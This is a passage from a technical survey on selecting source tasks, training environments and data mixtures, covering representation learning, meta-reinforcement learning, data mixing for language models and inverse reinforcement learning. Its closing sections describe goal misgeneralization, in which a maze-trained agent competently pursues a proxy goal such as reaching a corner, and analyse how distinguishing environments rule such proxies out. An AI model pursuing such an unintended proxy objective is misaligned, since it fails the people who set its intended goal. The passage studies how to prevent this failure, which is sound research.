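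Chen and Wang report no experiments and leave tests with language models to future work. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some indirect support for a shared subspace, though it infers rewards from observed decisions instead of comparisons. A low-rank reward model shared between tasks gave the best estimates for states observed only in other tasks. This held in all three domains and at every budget from 100 to 10,000 decisions per task, with the largest gains at small budgets. The result supports sharing features, but not allocating samples by relevance.

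The rewards of real groups are also unlikely to combine exactly into the target's reward. If ν is known, the algorithm uses no target data that could reveal a mismatch. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses a related online problem in which the sources deviate from the ideal preferences by a total of ω. Over K episodes with M sources, the lost reward depends on ω and on a statistical term of order √(K/M), so adding sources averages out the noise but doesn't remove the mismatch.

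Other active methods for preference learning, such as the one in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), mostly choose which responses to compare, not which group to ask. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a method that selects conversations and annotators together by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. That criterion suits a designer who wants to learn the whole reward function, whereas Chen and Wang's rule directs the budget towards one target group.

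### Representative tasks for meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a starting policy that a few gradient steps can adapt to any task in a family, such as controlling a walking robot with varying mass and friction. If many training tasks are nearly alike, simulating all of them wastes time. In *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Toso and Anderson (2025) keep a small weighted subset of the task pool, called a coreset.

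Their algorithm estimates a gradient g_j for each task j at the starting policy, by changing the policy slightly in random directions and measuring how the reward changes. It then adds tasks to the coreset one at a time. Each time, it picks the task that most reduces

Σ_j min_i ‖g_j − g_i‖,

the total distance from every task in the pool to the nearest task in the coreset. Each selected task gets a weight equal to the number of pool tasks closest to it. By the triangle inequality, the weighted sum of the selected gradients differs from the sum over the whole pool by at most this total distance.

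Zhan and colleagues claim that selection reduces the number of samples by a factor of order 1/ε. Suppose the pool has T tasks, the coreset has L, training takes J steps, and each gradient estimate uses m samples. Training on the whole pool takes TmJ samples. With selection, training takes LmJ and scoring the pool takes another Tm, so the saving is a factor of TJ/(LJ + T). If T and J both grow like 1/ε while L stays constant, the saving also grows like 1/ε. If the pool is fixed, the saving cannot exceed T/L at any accuracy. The claimed rate therefore depends on a pool that grows as the designer asks for more accuracy, and on a baseline that uses every task at every step.

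The tasks must also be similar enough for a few to represent the rest. The algorithm selects tasks only once, at the starting policy, but the error bound depends on the largest gradient difference between two tasks at any policy. Tasks with similar gradients at the start must therefore stay similar throughout training. The proof also assumes that a constant in the selection objective is of order ε. Because the objective is non-negative by definition, the total distance from the pool to any single task must then also be of order ε. Taken literally, this makes the tasks so similar that any one of them could represent the rest. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a small coreset may prevent convergence if the tasks differ too much.

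The experiments covered three simulated control problems, which were balancing a pole on a cart, a hopping robot and a two-legged walker. The algorithm chose from pools of 800 tasks for the first two and 1,600 for the walker, keeping 25% and 20% respectively. Averaged over five runs, training was about four times faster than with standard meta-learning. The hopper reached a reward of 120 after about 60 iterations, while the baseline reached about 90 after 200.

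These speed-ups are large, but they don't directly test the sample-complexity argument, in which selection reduces the number of samples each step needs and leaves the number of steps the same. In the experiments, each iteration used a batch of ten tasks (32 for the walker). On the hopper, an iteration took slightly longer with selection (3.72 seconds against 3.35), so the speed-up came from needing fewer iterations.

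Zhan and colleagues also trained controllers for linear systems with quadratic costs, where they claim a smaller saving, of order log(1/ε). Training on a weighted subset of 10 tasks from a pool of 40 converged faster than training on the full pool. A random subset, or the same subset without weights, did no better than the full pool, which suggests that the weights matter as much as the choice of tasks.

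A coreset represents the pool, even when the pool doesn't suit the target. In the ten-task example, where nine source tasks share a head, a coreset of two would keep one of those nine with a weight of nine and the tenth task with a weight of one. The designer maintains fewer tasks, but training still emphasises the first direction nine times as much as the second. Target-agnostic optimal design would weight the two directions equally.

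### Difficult tasks

Another common approach is to train on the tasks the model currently does worst on. Finding them normally requires testing the model on many tasks and discarding most of the results. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict the main model's loss on a task from the task's settings, such as a robot's mass and target speed. In each round, they draw a large set of candidate tasks, score each by its predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty, and train the main model on those with the highest scores.

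The aim is robustness, measured by the average result on the worst 10% of tasks. By this measure, the predictive method's returns on simulated robots were more than 20% higher than those of uniform sampling on every meta-reinforcement-learning benchmark. Average returns over all tasks were mixed. On one benchmark, choosing hard tasks by testing them took 35% more time than uniform sampling, while the predictive method avoided the extra simulations.

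The predictions only need to rank the tasks roughly. In a curve-fitting experiment, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was between 0.4 and 0.8 and fell during training. Selecting from eight times as many candidates as the batch could hold increased the average error, probably because training then focused on too small a part of the task range.

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to its relevance to the target. A high loss can mean that the model has little data on some feature direction, and then more training on that task improves coverage. But the loss can also be high because the task is very noisy or impossible, and a hard task may share no features with the target. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that methods based purely on the worst cases did badly in a simulated lunar landing, which they attribute to frequent sampling of unsolvable tasks. Their uncertainty bonus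 reduces this problem, but their method still chooses tasks without regard to a target.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

In the theory above, every source task has its own head, so even a task with reversed preferences can help. A language model trained with reinforcement learning usually has no separate heads, so all tasks update the same weights, and training on one can make the model worse at another. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on 21 environments at once gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

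Developers can measure such effects directly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a separate copy of a small language model on each of six negotiation environments and tested every copy on all six. Training on one price-negotiation environment raised the score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Gains were smaller between environments with different structures. The researchers then used these measurements to decide the order of training. Measuring transfer this way requires a full training run for every source environment.

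Training on one subject can also improve performance on another that seems unrelated. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved performance on algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%, so a designer who judged relevance by topic would have overlooked a useful source.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates relevance during training. The developer supplies a small validation set of problems from the target task. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm computes the average policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve accuracy. The algorithm does the same for each candidate training problem and keeps those whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with the validation gradient. After the model trains on them, the algorithm recomputes all the gradients and selects again.

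They compared this rule with random selection, with a rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time, and with a rule that compares gradients only within the training pool. One experiment targeted Countdown, a game of reaching a given number by arithmetic, but only 12% of the problems in the pool were from Countdown. In another, they replaced the rewards on half the training problems with coin flips. A third used 808,000 questions collected from the web. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

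| Selection rule | Countdown | Half the rewards random | Web data, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the validation gradient | 34.0 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| Match gradients within the pool | 28.2 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| Random | 10.4 | 37.2 | 45.0 |
| Solved about half the time | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.3 |

Selection by difficulty can fail when rewards are random. If a coin flip decides the reward, the model appears to solve any problem half the time, so more than 80% of the problems the difficulty rule chose were corrupted. Selecting with validation gradients reduced that share to 18% at the start and 30% after 100 steps. The gain on the web data was much smaller, about two points over random selection.

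On Countdown, even ten validation problems gave 32.7% accuracy. Without labels, the algorithm filled 93% of its first selection with Countdown problems, although a developer could have selected them by their source.

Unlike the relevance vector, cosine similarity ranks each problem separately by its immediate benefit, so it could select problems that all teach the same skill when the target needs several. Recomputing the gradients should help, because once the model has learned that skill, the validation gradient points towards the skills it still lacks. The method also excludes sources with reversed preferences, which is correct when all tasks share the same weights.

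Yang and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative validation set would lead to selecting the wrong problems. They estimate that their selection method adds about 65% more computation. Their reported settings give 52%, but 65% would be right if the model attempted each validation problem 128 times instead of 16. The table compares equal numbers of training steps, so random selection used less computation. In the web experiment, though, random selection got worse after 120 steps, and longer training would not have closed the gap.

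If no single target is known, a developer can try to raise accuracy on whichever training task the model does worst on. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how often each task appears according to its current reward and recent improvement. When sampling was based on reward alone, it collapsed onto whichever task was worst at the time. The method also corrects for problems on which all the model's attempts get the same reward. Such problems produce no gradient in this kind of training, so a task with many of them would otherwise get less training than intended.

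Ramesh and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle. With their method, accuracy on the worst of the nine tasks was 46.3%, 16 percentage points higher than with uniform sampling and 6 points higher than with a stronger baseline that discards problems without a gradient. Training on the three kinds of puzzle one after another reached at most 41.1%. Emphasizing the worst task more lowered average accuracy. They leave robustness to tasks outside the training mixture for future work.

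## Reweighting tasks instead of collecting more data from them

The algorithms described so far change how many samples each source task supplies. A designer who already has all the data can instead change how much each task counts in the training loss, for example by multiplying one task's squared errors by ten. Adding samples from a task and increasing its weight both give it more influence on the fitted model, but only new samples add information.

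In the ten-task example, nine source tasks have head (1, 0), a tenth has head (0, 1), and the target has head (1, 1). Suppose the designer knows the heads and has 100 samples from each task. Multiplying the tenth task's errors by nine doesn't change the fitted model, because only that task depends on the second feature and the same model still minimises its errors. The model's error on the target is about σ²d(1/900 + 1/100). If the designer draws 800 more samples from the tenth task, the error falls to σ²d(1/900 + 1/900), a fifth of what it was.

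### When reweighting cannot help

If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every task, the negative log-likelihood of the pooled data is the total squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Ordinary least squares, which counts every sample equally, is therefore the maximum-likelihood fit. Standard theory shows that when the model is correct, reweighting cannot improve on this fit in the limit of large samples.

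Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a version for finite samples. Covariate shift means that the source and target have different inputs but the same relationship between input and output. The multi-task model fits this description if the task's number counts as part of the input and the few target samples count as part of the training data. Ignoring logarithms, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of order

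Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/N,

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one source or target sample reveals about the unknown parameters. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

When the heads are known, the formula reduces to σ²d times w_0ᵀM⁻¹w_0, the expression from optimal design, where M = Σn_t w_t w_tᵀ. M depends on the sample sizes n_t but not on any weights in the loss. The theorem requires I_S to be invertible, so it doesn't directly cover an unknown representation, where the data determine only the product BW and not B and W separately. The large-sample argument still applies to that product.

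Weights can also do harm. Suppose two source tasks have the same head, one with 1,000 samples and the other with 100, and the designer gives each task half the total weight. If task t has a share ω_t of the weight, the variance of the fit corresponds to an effective sample size of

N_ω = (Σω_t²/n_t)⁻¹,

which is 364 here, although the designer has 1,100 samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, N_ω never exceeds the true number of samples, and equals it only when every sample counts equally.

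If the noise variance differs between tasks, maximum likelihood already weights each sample by 1/σ_t². But those weights depend on how noisy a task is, not on how relevant it is to the target.

### When it can help

Suppose the model in the ten-task example can have only one feature. With 100 samples per task, leaving out the first feature adds 900 units to the total squared error, while leaving out the second adds 100, so an unweighted fit keeps the first. This representation is useless for a target with head (0, 1), however much data there is. Multiplying the tenth task's errors by more than nine makes the fit keep the second feature instead. Collecting enough extra samples from the tenth task would have the same effect, but reweighting requires no new data.

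The same reasoning applies whenever the model is wrong. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that unweighted fitting then finds the best approximation for the source distribution, which can be far from the best one for the target. Ge and colleagues showed that weighting each sample by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source distribution is optimal for certain kinds of misspecification. Their proof requires this ratio to be bounded, and reweighting cannot supply a direction that the target needs if the source data never include it.

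Weights also matter when tasks conflict, because a single representation must compromise between them. With limited computing time, training ends before the model has learned everything in the data, and the weights affect what it learns first.

### Target-aware weighted training

In *Weighted Training for Cross-Task Learning*, Chen, Crammer and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that all tasks share one ideal representation. They fit the representation and source heads by minimising Σω_t L_t, where L_t is the average loss on task t and the weights ω_t are non-negative and add up to 1. They aimed to choose the weights so that the representation suits the target.

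They measure this with a task distance. The definition fits the best target head on top of the representation that would minimise the weighted source loss with unlimited data. The distance is how much the resulting target loss exceeds the loss with the target's own best representation. If several representations tie on the source tasks, the definition uses the one that is worst for the target.

They state that the distance is zero if all tasks have the same best representation, but this is true only if the source tasks also cover the target. In the earlier example with source heads (a_t, 0) and target head (0, 1), one representation works for every task, but the source tasks do not determine its second feature, so the distance is large for every choice of weights.

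The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. With the weights fixed, take a few gradient steps on the weighted source loss.
2. With the representation fixed, take a few gradient steps on the target head.
3. Increase the weights of source tasks whose gradients resemble the target's, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

In step 3, the algorithm multiplies each weight by an exponential factor. The exact formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, so the experiments used the cosine similarity between gradients instead, computed on 64 random examples per task. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of similarity to select reinforcement-learning problems. In a joint-training version, the target data also help train the representation and have their own weight.

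The guarantee bounds the excess target loss by the sum of the error in the target head, the error in learning the representation from the source data, and the task distance. With fixed weights, the representation error depends on the effective sample size N_ω, so reweighting can reduce the task distance but cannot add data.

For learned weights, the theorem assumes similar sample sizes and a constant limit on the ratio between any two weights, so it doesn't cover dropping a harmful task completely. It also doesn't show that the learned weights give a smaller distance than equal weights would. Chen, Crammer and colleagues also give a condition under which some weights make the distance zero, but the weights in their proof depend on the representation, while training must use the same weights for all representations.

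They tested the algorithm with BERT, a pre-trained language model, on four tasks that label the words in a sentence, such as marking parts of speech or finding names. Each task in turn was the target, with 100 to 500 sentences, while the other three supplied 9,000 sentences each. The table gives average scores. Training on the target sentences alone scored 44.2.

| Training method | Without learned weights | With learned weights |
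|---|---|---|
| Source tasks first, then the target | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| All tasks together, equal weight per sentence | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| All tasks together, equal weight per task | 77.8 | 79.2 |

Learned weights added 1.4 to 4.1 points. Giving each task equal weight added 15.7 points, because weighting every sentence equally had left the target with less than 2% of the loss. The benefit of learned weights shrank with more target data. For finding names, it fell from 4.9 points with 500 target sentences to 0.3 points with 8,000, when there were eight times as many source sentences.

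The learned weights raise doubts about how much the source tasks contributed. When the target was part-of-speech tagging and all tasks started with equal weight, the algorithm ended with 99.86% of the weight on the target. A run that used these final weights from the start scored 86.9%, while training on the target alone scored 34.4%, although the two losses were almost identical. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from how training proceeded. The target-only model received 16 updates, from four passes over 100 sentences in batches of 32.

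Chen, Du and Jamieson point out that this approach assumes the designer can go through the full dataset of every source task, and so doesn't count the data needed to learn the relevance vector. Target-aware weighting is useful when the designer already has the data and some tasks are harmful. Adaptive sampling is for designers who want to avoid collecting or processing most of the data.

### Mixing data sources for language models

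Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from many sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. These sources, usually called domains, correspond to source tasks, and the developer has to choose each domain's share of the training data.

Increasing a domain's share of the training data adds information only if the domain has unused text. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining usually processes each sample only once, so a larger share normally adds new text. Once all of the domain's text has been used, a larger share repeats text, which affects the loss in the same way as a larger weight.

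Even in a single pass, adding new text from a domain is better than increasing its weight. Doubling the domain's samples or its weight has the same effect on the average gradient, but doubling the samples doubles the variance of the domain's contribution, while doubling the weight quadruples it. Reweighting can still be more convenient. *DomainPilot* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, notes that changing the domains' shares of the data during training disrupts the order in which the system reads data and can leave processors idle, while reweighting changes only the loss calculation.

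*DoReMi*, an influential early method, reweights domains first in the loss and then in sampling. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on a standard mixture. They then trained a second model of the same size, repeatedly raising the loss weight of domains where it did worse than the reference, to minimise the worst excess loss on any domain. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from favouring text that is simply unpredictable. Finally, they averaged the domain weights over training and used them as sampling shares for a new model with 8 billion parameters.

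On The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, this raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. Loss fell on every domain, even those that received a smaller share.

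The gain was less consistent on a second collection with eight domains, where one round of the method did about as well as uniform shares. A second round, which used the first round's shares to train the reference model, did as well as shares that other developers had tuned on the test tasks. The chosen mixture also depended on the size of the small model. On The Pile, the 280-million-parameter model put 61% of the weight on one collection of web text, while a model with a billion parameters put the most weight on a different one.

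### Comparisons with uniform sampling

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods against uniform shares on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The measure was average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows how each method changed perplexity relative to uniform shares.

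| Method | Better than uniform | Change on all seven sources | Worst change | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | +0.49 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | +1.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.18 | +0.55 | one per source |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +0.70 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +0.95 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0 |

No earlier method beat uniform shares on all six combinations. The paper's own method, Aioli, did, but its average improvement was 0.27 points on a perplexity of about 34, or less than 1%. The comparison also puts DoReMi at a disadvantage, because it measures average loss while DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss.

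They traced the failures to assumptions about how domains affect one another. All the learned methods assume that loss on domain i depends on the shares through a matrix A, where A_ij is how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. This form fitted their measurements well, but the methods often used the wrong values for A. DoReMi sets every off-diagonal entry to zero, which ignores transfer between domains. Aioli estimates A during the main run by training briefly on different mixtures and measuring how the losses change.

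Later work also finds that simple mixtures are hard to beat. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes uniform and proportional sampling as strong baselines. *TANDEM* (2026) reports that its method performed about as well as its competitors when data were plentiful and clearly better when data were scarce.

A low average or worst-case loss also doesn't guarantee coverage. In the earlier example with unit-length source heads whose second coordinate is ±0.1, a representation without the second feature has an excess risk of only 0.01 on every source task, yet it captures nothing of a target with head (0, 1). DoReMi and Aioli set their weights using losses on the training domains, so neither would detect this problem.

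*SampleMix* (2025) samples text by quality and diversity, without using a target task or the domain losses. It matched its baselines' accuracy in 1.4 to 2.1 times fewer training steps, but diverse text does not necessarily cover the directions a particular target task needs.

### Mixtures tuned to a target

Other methods choose the mixture by its measured effect on a target. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the problem as finding the mixture that minimises loss on a target distribution, given a fixed model size and number of training tokens. The usual approach is to train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts target loss from the mixture proportions, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

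Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* the version they used in developing the Olmo 3 language models. The target is average performance on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, measured in bits per byte, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. They fit a separate formula for each task, using models with 30 million parameters. For T domains, they recommend at least 3(T + 1) small training runs, or 195 for 64 domains.

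They tested the method with a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens from 64 domains. The mixture from a full search improved the average score by 12.2% over natural proportions, in which each domain's share matches its size. When they changed the set of domains, they kept many of the old ratios and still gained 11.6% to 12.0% with about a quarter to a third as many small runs as a full search. One of these mixtures matched the final score of natural proportions in 20,000 steps instead of 61,000. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the 272 small runs used to find that mixture took about a quarter as much computation as the full billion-parameter run, so the saving is substantial even including the search.

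The gain is large partly because the method directly minimises this score. The predictions are also imperfect. In the large model, the mixture with the best predicted score did worse than one chosen with a penalty for moving away from natural proportions. The rankings of mixtures in 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 with those in billion-parameter models, but the correlation was only 0.73 for one-million-parameter models.

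Chen, Murray and colleagues also limit how often the mixture can repeat text. If code makes up 5% of the available text but 40% of the mixture, training on as many tokens as the available text contains would mean going through the code eight times. They cite earlier evidence that up to four passes cause little harm, and use four as the limit. With tighter limits, the best mixture included more literature, probably because text from the most useful domains had run out.

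*FastMix* (2026) uses loss on one collection of web text as a stand-in for general ability and adjusts the shares by gradient descent with a single small model. It averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for CLIMB and 47.2 for RegMix, two earlier search methods.

Tuning to a target can make a model worse at other tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture that developers optimised for groups of benchmarks. The mixture brought large gains on the targets, especially coding and mathematics, and some gains on tests they had not used for tuning. However, it slightly lowered scores on several common-sense tests.

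The best mixture for a given target can also change with scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares a simple formula for target loss, in which the best mixture is the same at every scale, with one in which it depends on model size and the amount of training. The second formula fits the training runs more closely. If that formula is right, the best mixture found with small models may be wrong for a large one.

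## Choosing training environments to rule out unwanted objectives

The choice of training data affects which goal an agent learns, as well as how well it performs. Suppose a designer uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" then earn the same reward in every maze, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere, a mouse that learned the wrong goal will still run efficiently to the top-left corner.

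Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in the new environment but pursues a proxy goal, an unintended objective that earned nearly the same reward in training. The maze example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), who credit the term to two 2022 papers that showed the effect in trained agents. The obvious remedy is to add distinguishing environments, where the two goals lead to different behaviour and reward. In this example, those are mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

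### The same matrix with the roles exchanged

In the multi-task model, an output is the product φ(x)·w of a feature vector and a head. In representation learning, the features are unknown, and the source tasks help identify them by applying different heads to similar inputs. When the question is which objective the data support, the features are known and the unknown is a single fixed head, the vector θ of reward weights. An outcome with features x earns the reward θ·x plus noise, and the environments help identify θ by producing different feature vectors.

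| | Source tasks | Training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The shared features | The reward weights θ |
| What the designer varies | Heads w_t | Feature vectors x_e |
| Information matrix | Σ n_t w_t w_tᵀ | Σ n_e x_e x_eᵀ |
| Requirement | The heads span the feature space | The feature vectors span the feature space |

In both cases, the requirement is that the information matrix be invertible, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least.

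In the maze, let the first feature be 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and let the second record the corner in the same way. "Reach the cheese" has weights (1, 0) and "reach the corner" has weights (0, 1). Suppose that in 99% of levels (individual mazes) the cheese lies in the corner and a successful mouse produces the features (1, 1). In the other 1% it reaches the cheese but not the corner, which gives (1, −1). The information matrix per sample is then

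0.99 · [1 1; 1 1] + 0.01 · [1 −1; −1 1] = [1 0.98; 0.98 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1.98 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.02 in the direction (1, −1). The two goals differ by (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which is exactly the weak direction. After N samples, the estimate of θ in that direction has variance σ²/(0.02N).

With an even split between the two kinds of level, the matrix is the identity, so both eigenvalues are 1 and the variance falls to σ²/N. Separating the goals then takes one-fiftieth as many samples. If a share α of the levels is distinguishing, the eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1) is 2α. If α is zero, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and no number of samples can separate the goals. This matches the earlier case in which no source head used the second feature.

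Using only distinguishing levels would double the eigenvalue again, to 2, and separate these two goals with half as many samples as the even split. But it would leave the direction (1, 1) without data. "Avoid the corner", with weights (0, −1), predicts the same reward of 1 as "reach the cheese" for the outcome (1, −1), so the designer would have ruled out one proxy but not this one. The choice is similar to that between target-aware and target-agnostic selection. A designer who worries about a single known rival should concentrate on the levels that separate it from the intended goal, while one who wants to exclude every rival should maximise the smallest eigenvalue. Each sample here adds 2 to the sum of the eigenvalues, so no mixture of these levels gives a higher smallest eigenvalue than the even split.

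### Watching an expert in several environments

The calculation above assumes that an observer sees noisy rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees only an expert's behavior and has to infer the reward function that explains it. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, an expert who wants the cheese behaves just like one who wants the corner.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine the reward. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because some changes to a reward function, such as adding a constant to the reward of every state or doubling all the rewards, leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless. They also include the constant reward in this category, which is consistent with any observation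 because it makes all behaviour optimal. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in the ones observed. Observing behaviour in more environments can remove this second kind.

They assume that the expert behaves optimally and that each state has a fixed reward, so the reward function is a vector R with one entry per state. A policy π, which specifies an action in each state, is optimal exactly when

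(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a contains those for always taking action a, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the policy, so the condition means that no single change of action leads to better states on average. For an observed policy, the condition is a set of linear inequalities in R. The reward functions that satisfy them form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each new environment can remove part of it.

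For example, suppose an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may have a smaller reward. Suppose that in another maze, with x eleven steps away and y four, the agent goes to y and stays there. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the other squares are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x. A maze in which the agent still prefers x gives an upper limit on y's value relative to x.

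### How many environments are enough

If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's algorithm needs only about log(n/ε) environments to find the rewards of n states to within a fraction ε of their range. It starts by looking for the best state. It pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions, one that stays put and one that moves to the other state of the pair. The agent's choice shows which state in each pair is at least as good as the other. Each environment tests all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates. A similar search finds the worst state.

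The algorithm then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state. The agent can stay there or accept a gamble that moves it permanently to the worst state with probability p or to the best state with probability 1 − p. The agent's choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the gamble's expected value. The algorithm finds every reward by adjusting p with a binary search, run for all states at once. With 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, each of the three searches takes about seven rounds, so 21 environments suffice.

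Few environments are needed because each one provides information about nearly every state. This requires the observer to see what the agent would do in every state, not just along one path. It also requires environments that can move an agent between any two states, which no physical maze allows.

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed set of environments. For each environment, the rule computes the smallest volume that observing the agent there could remove from the polytope, whichever of the remaining reward functions is true. It then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. If the best adaptive strategy can guarantee removing a volume V* with m environments, the greedy rule gets within ε of V* after m·ln(V*/ε) environments. This is because each greedy choice closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap, since a cut never removes more volume after other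 cuts than it would have before them. For example, if the best strategy needs five environments, the greedy rule needs at most about 23 to remove 99% as much volume.

Volume is an imperfect measure of what the observer still doesn't know. A rectangle with sides of 1 and 0.01 has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1, but it leaves one direction completely undetermined. If the true goal and a proxy differ in that direction, the observer may be unable to rule the proxy out even when the volume is tiny. Determinant-based criteria in optimal design have the same problem, because the determinant of the information matrix can be large even when its smallest eigenvalue is small.

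In their experiments, the greedy rule reduced the largest error in any state's reward. They used a 10 × 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer could choose where to put walls. The exact greedy step is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with ten random mazes and 1,000 sampled reward functions per round.

The best single maze out of 100 left an error of more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule's largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Mistaking a square worth 1 for a worthless one gives an error of 1, so the random mazes had typically left at least one of the small rewards unmeasured. The greedy rule needed 16 mazes to reach about the same error as the better random method reached with 25. It was still improving at 25, while the random methods seemed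 to have stalled.

### What two environments can identify

An optimal expert reveals only which action is best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an expert who sometimes takes other actions, with probabilities that show how much worse they are. The expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Here Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ is a known constant that sets how random the choices are.

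Even if the observer knows these probabilities exactly, one environment does not identify the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy π and the values v:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching each. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 rewards, but the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The 100 values in v remain free.

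The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Suppose λ = 1 and the expert, choosing between left and right, goes left 73% of the time. The value of going left is then higher by 1. This difference could come entirely from immediate reward or entirely from better prospects in the next state. A second expert with the same reward function but a discount factor of 0 ignores the future. If this expert also goes left 73% of the time, the difference comes from immediate reward. If it goes left and right equally often, the difference comes entirely from future rewards.

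More generally, Cao and colleagues showed that two environments, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a)·w̃(s′), for all s and a,

has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary between states. The symbols with a tilde refer to the second environment. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Changing the discount factor alone isn't always enough. If no action affects the next state, behaviour contains no information about how the expert values future states, whatever the discount factor.

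Like full rank of W in representation learning, this condition shows only whether the data determine the answer in principle. Two almost identical environments can satisfy it, but small errors in the estimated action probabilities would then cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system of equations. The smallest is always zero because constant functions solve the equation. The observer should pick two environments that differ substantially, just as the designer of source tasks wants the smallest singular value of W to be large.

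Two environments are enough here, whereas Amin and Singh need a number that grows with the number of states. This is mainly because the result here assumes the expert's exact choice probabilities, which give equations, while Amin and Singh assume optimal choices, which give only inequalities. Real demonstrations provide a limited sample of choices, and λ is rarely known, so in practice two environments would often be too few.

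### Choosing the next demonstration

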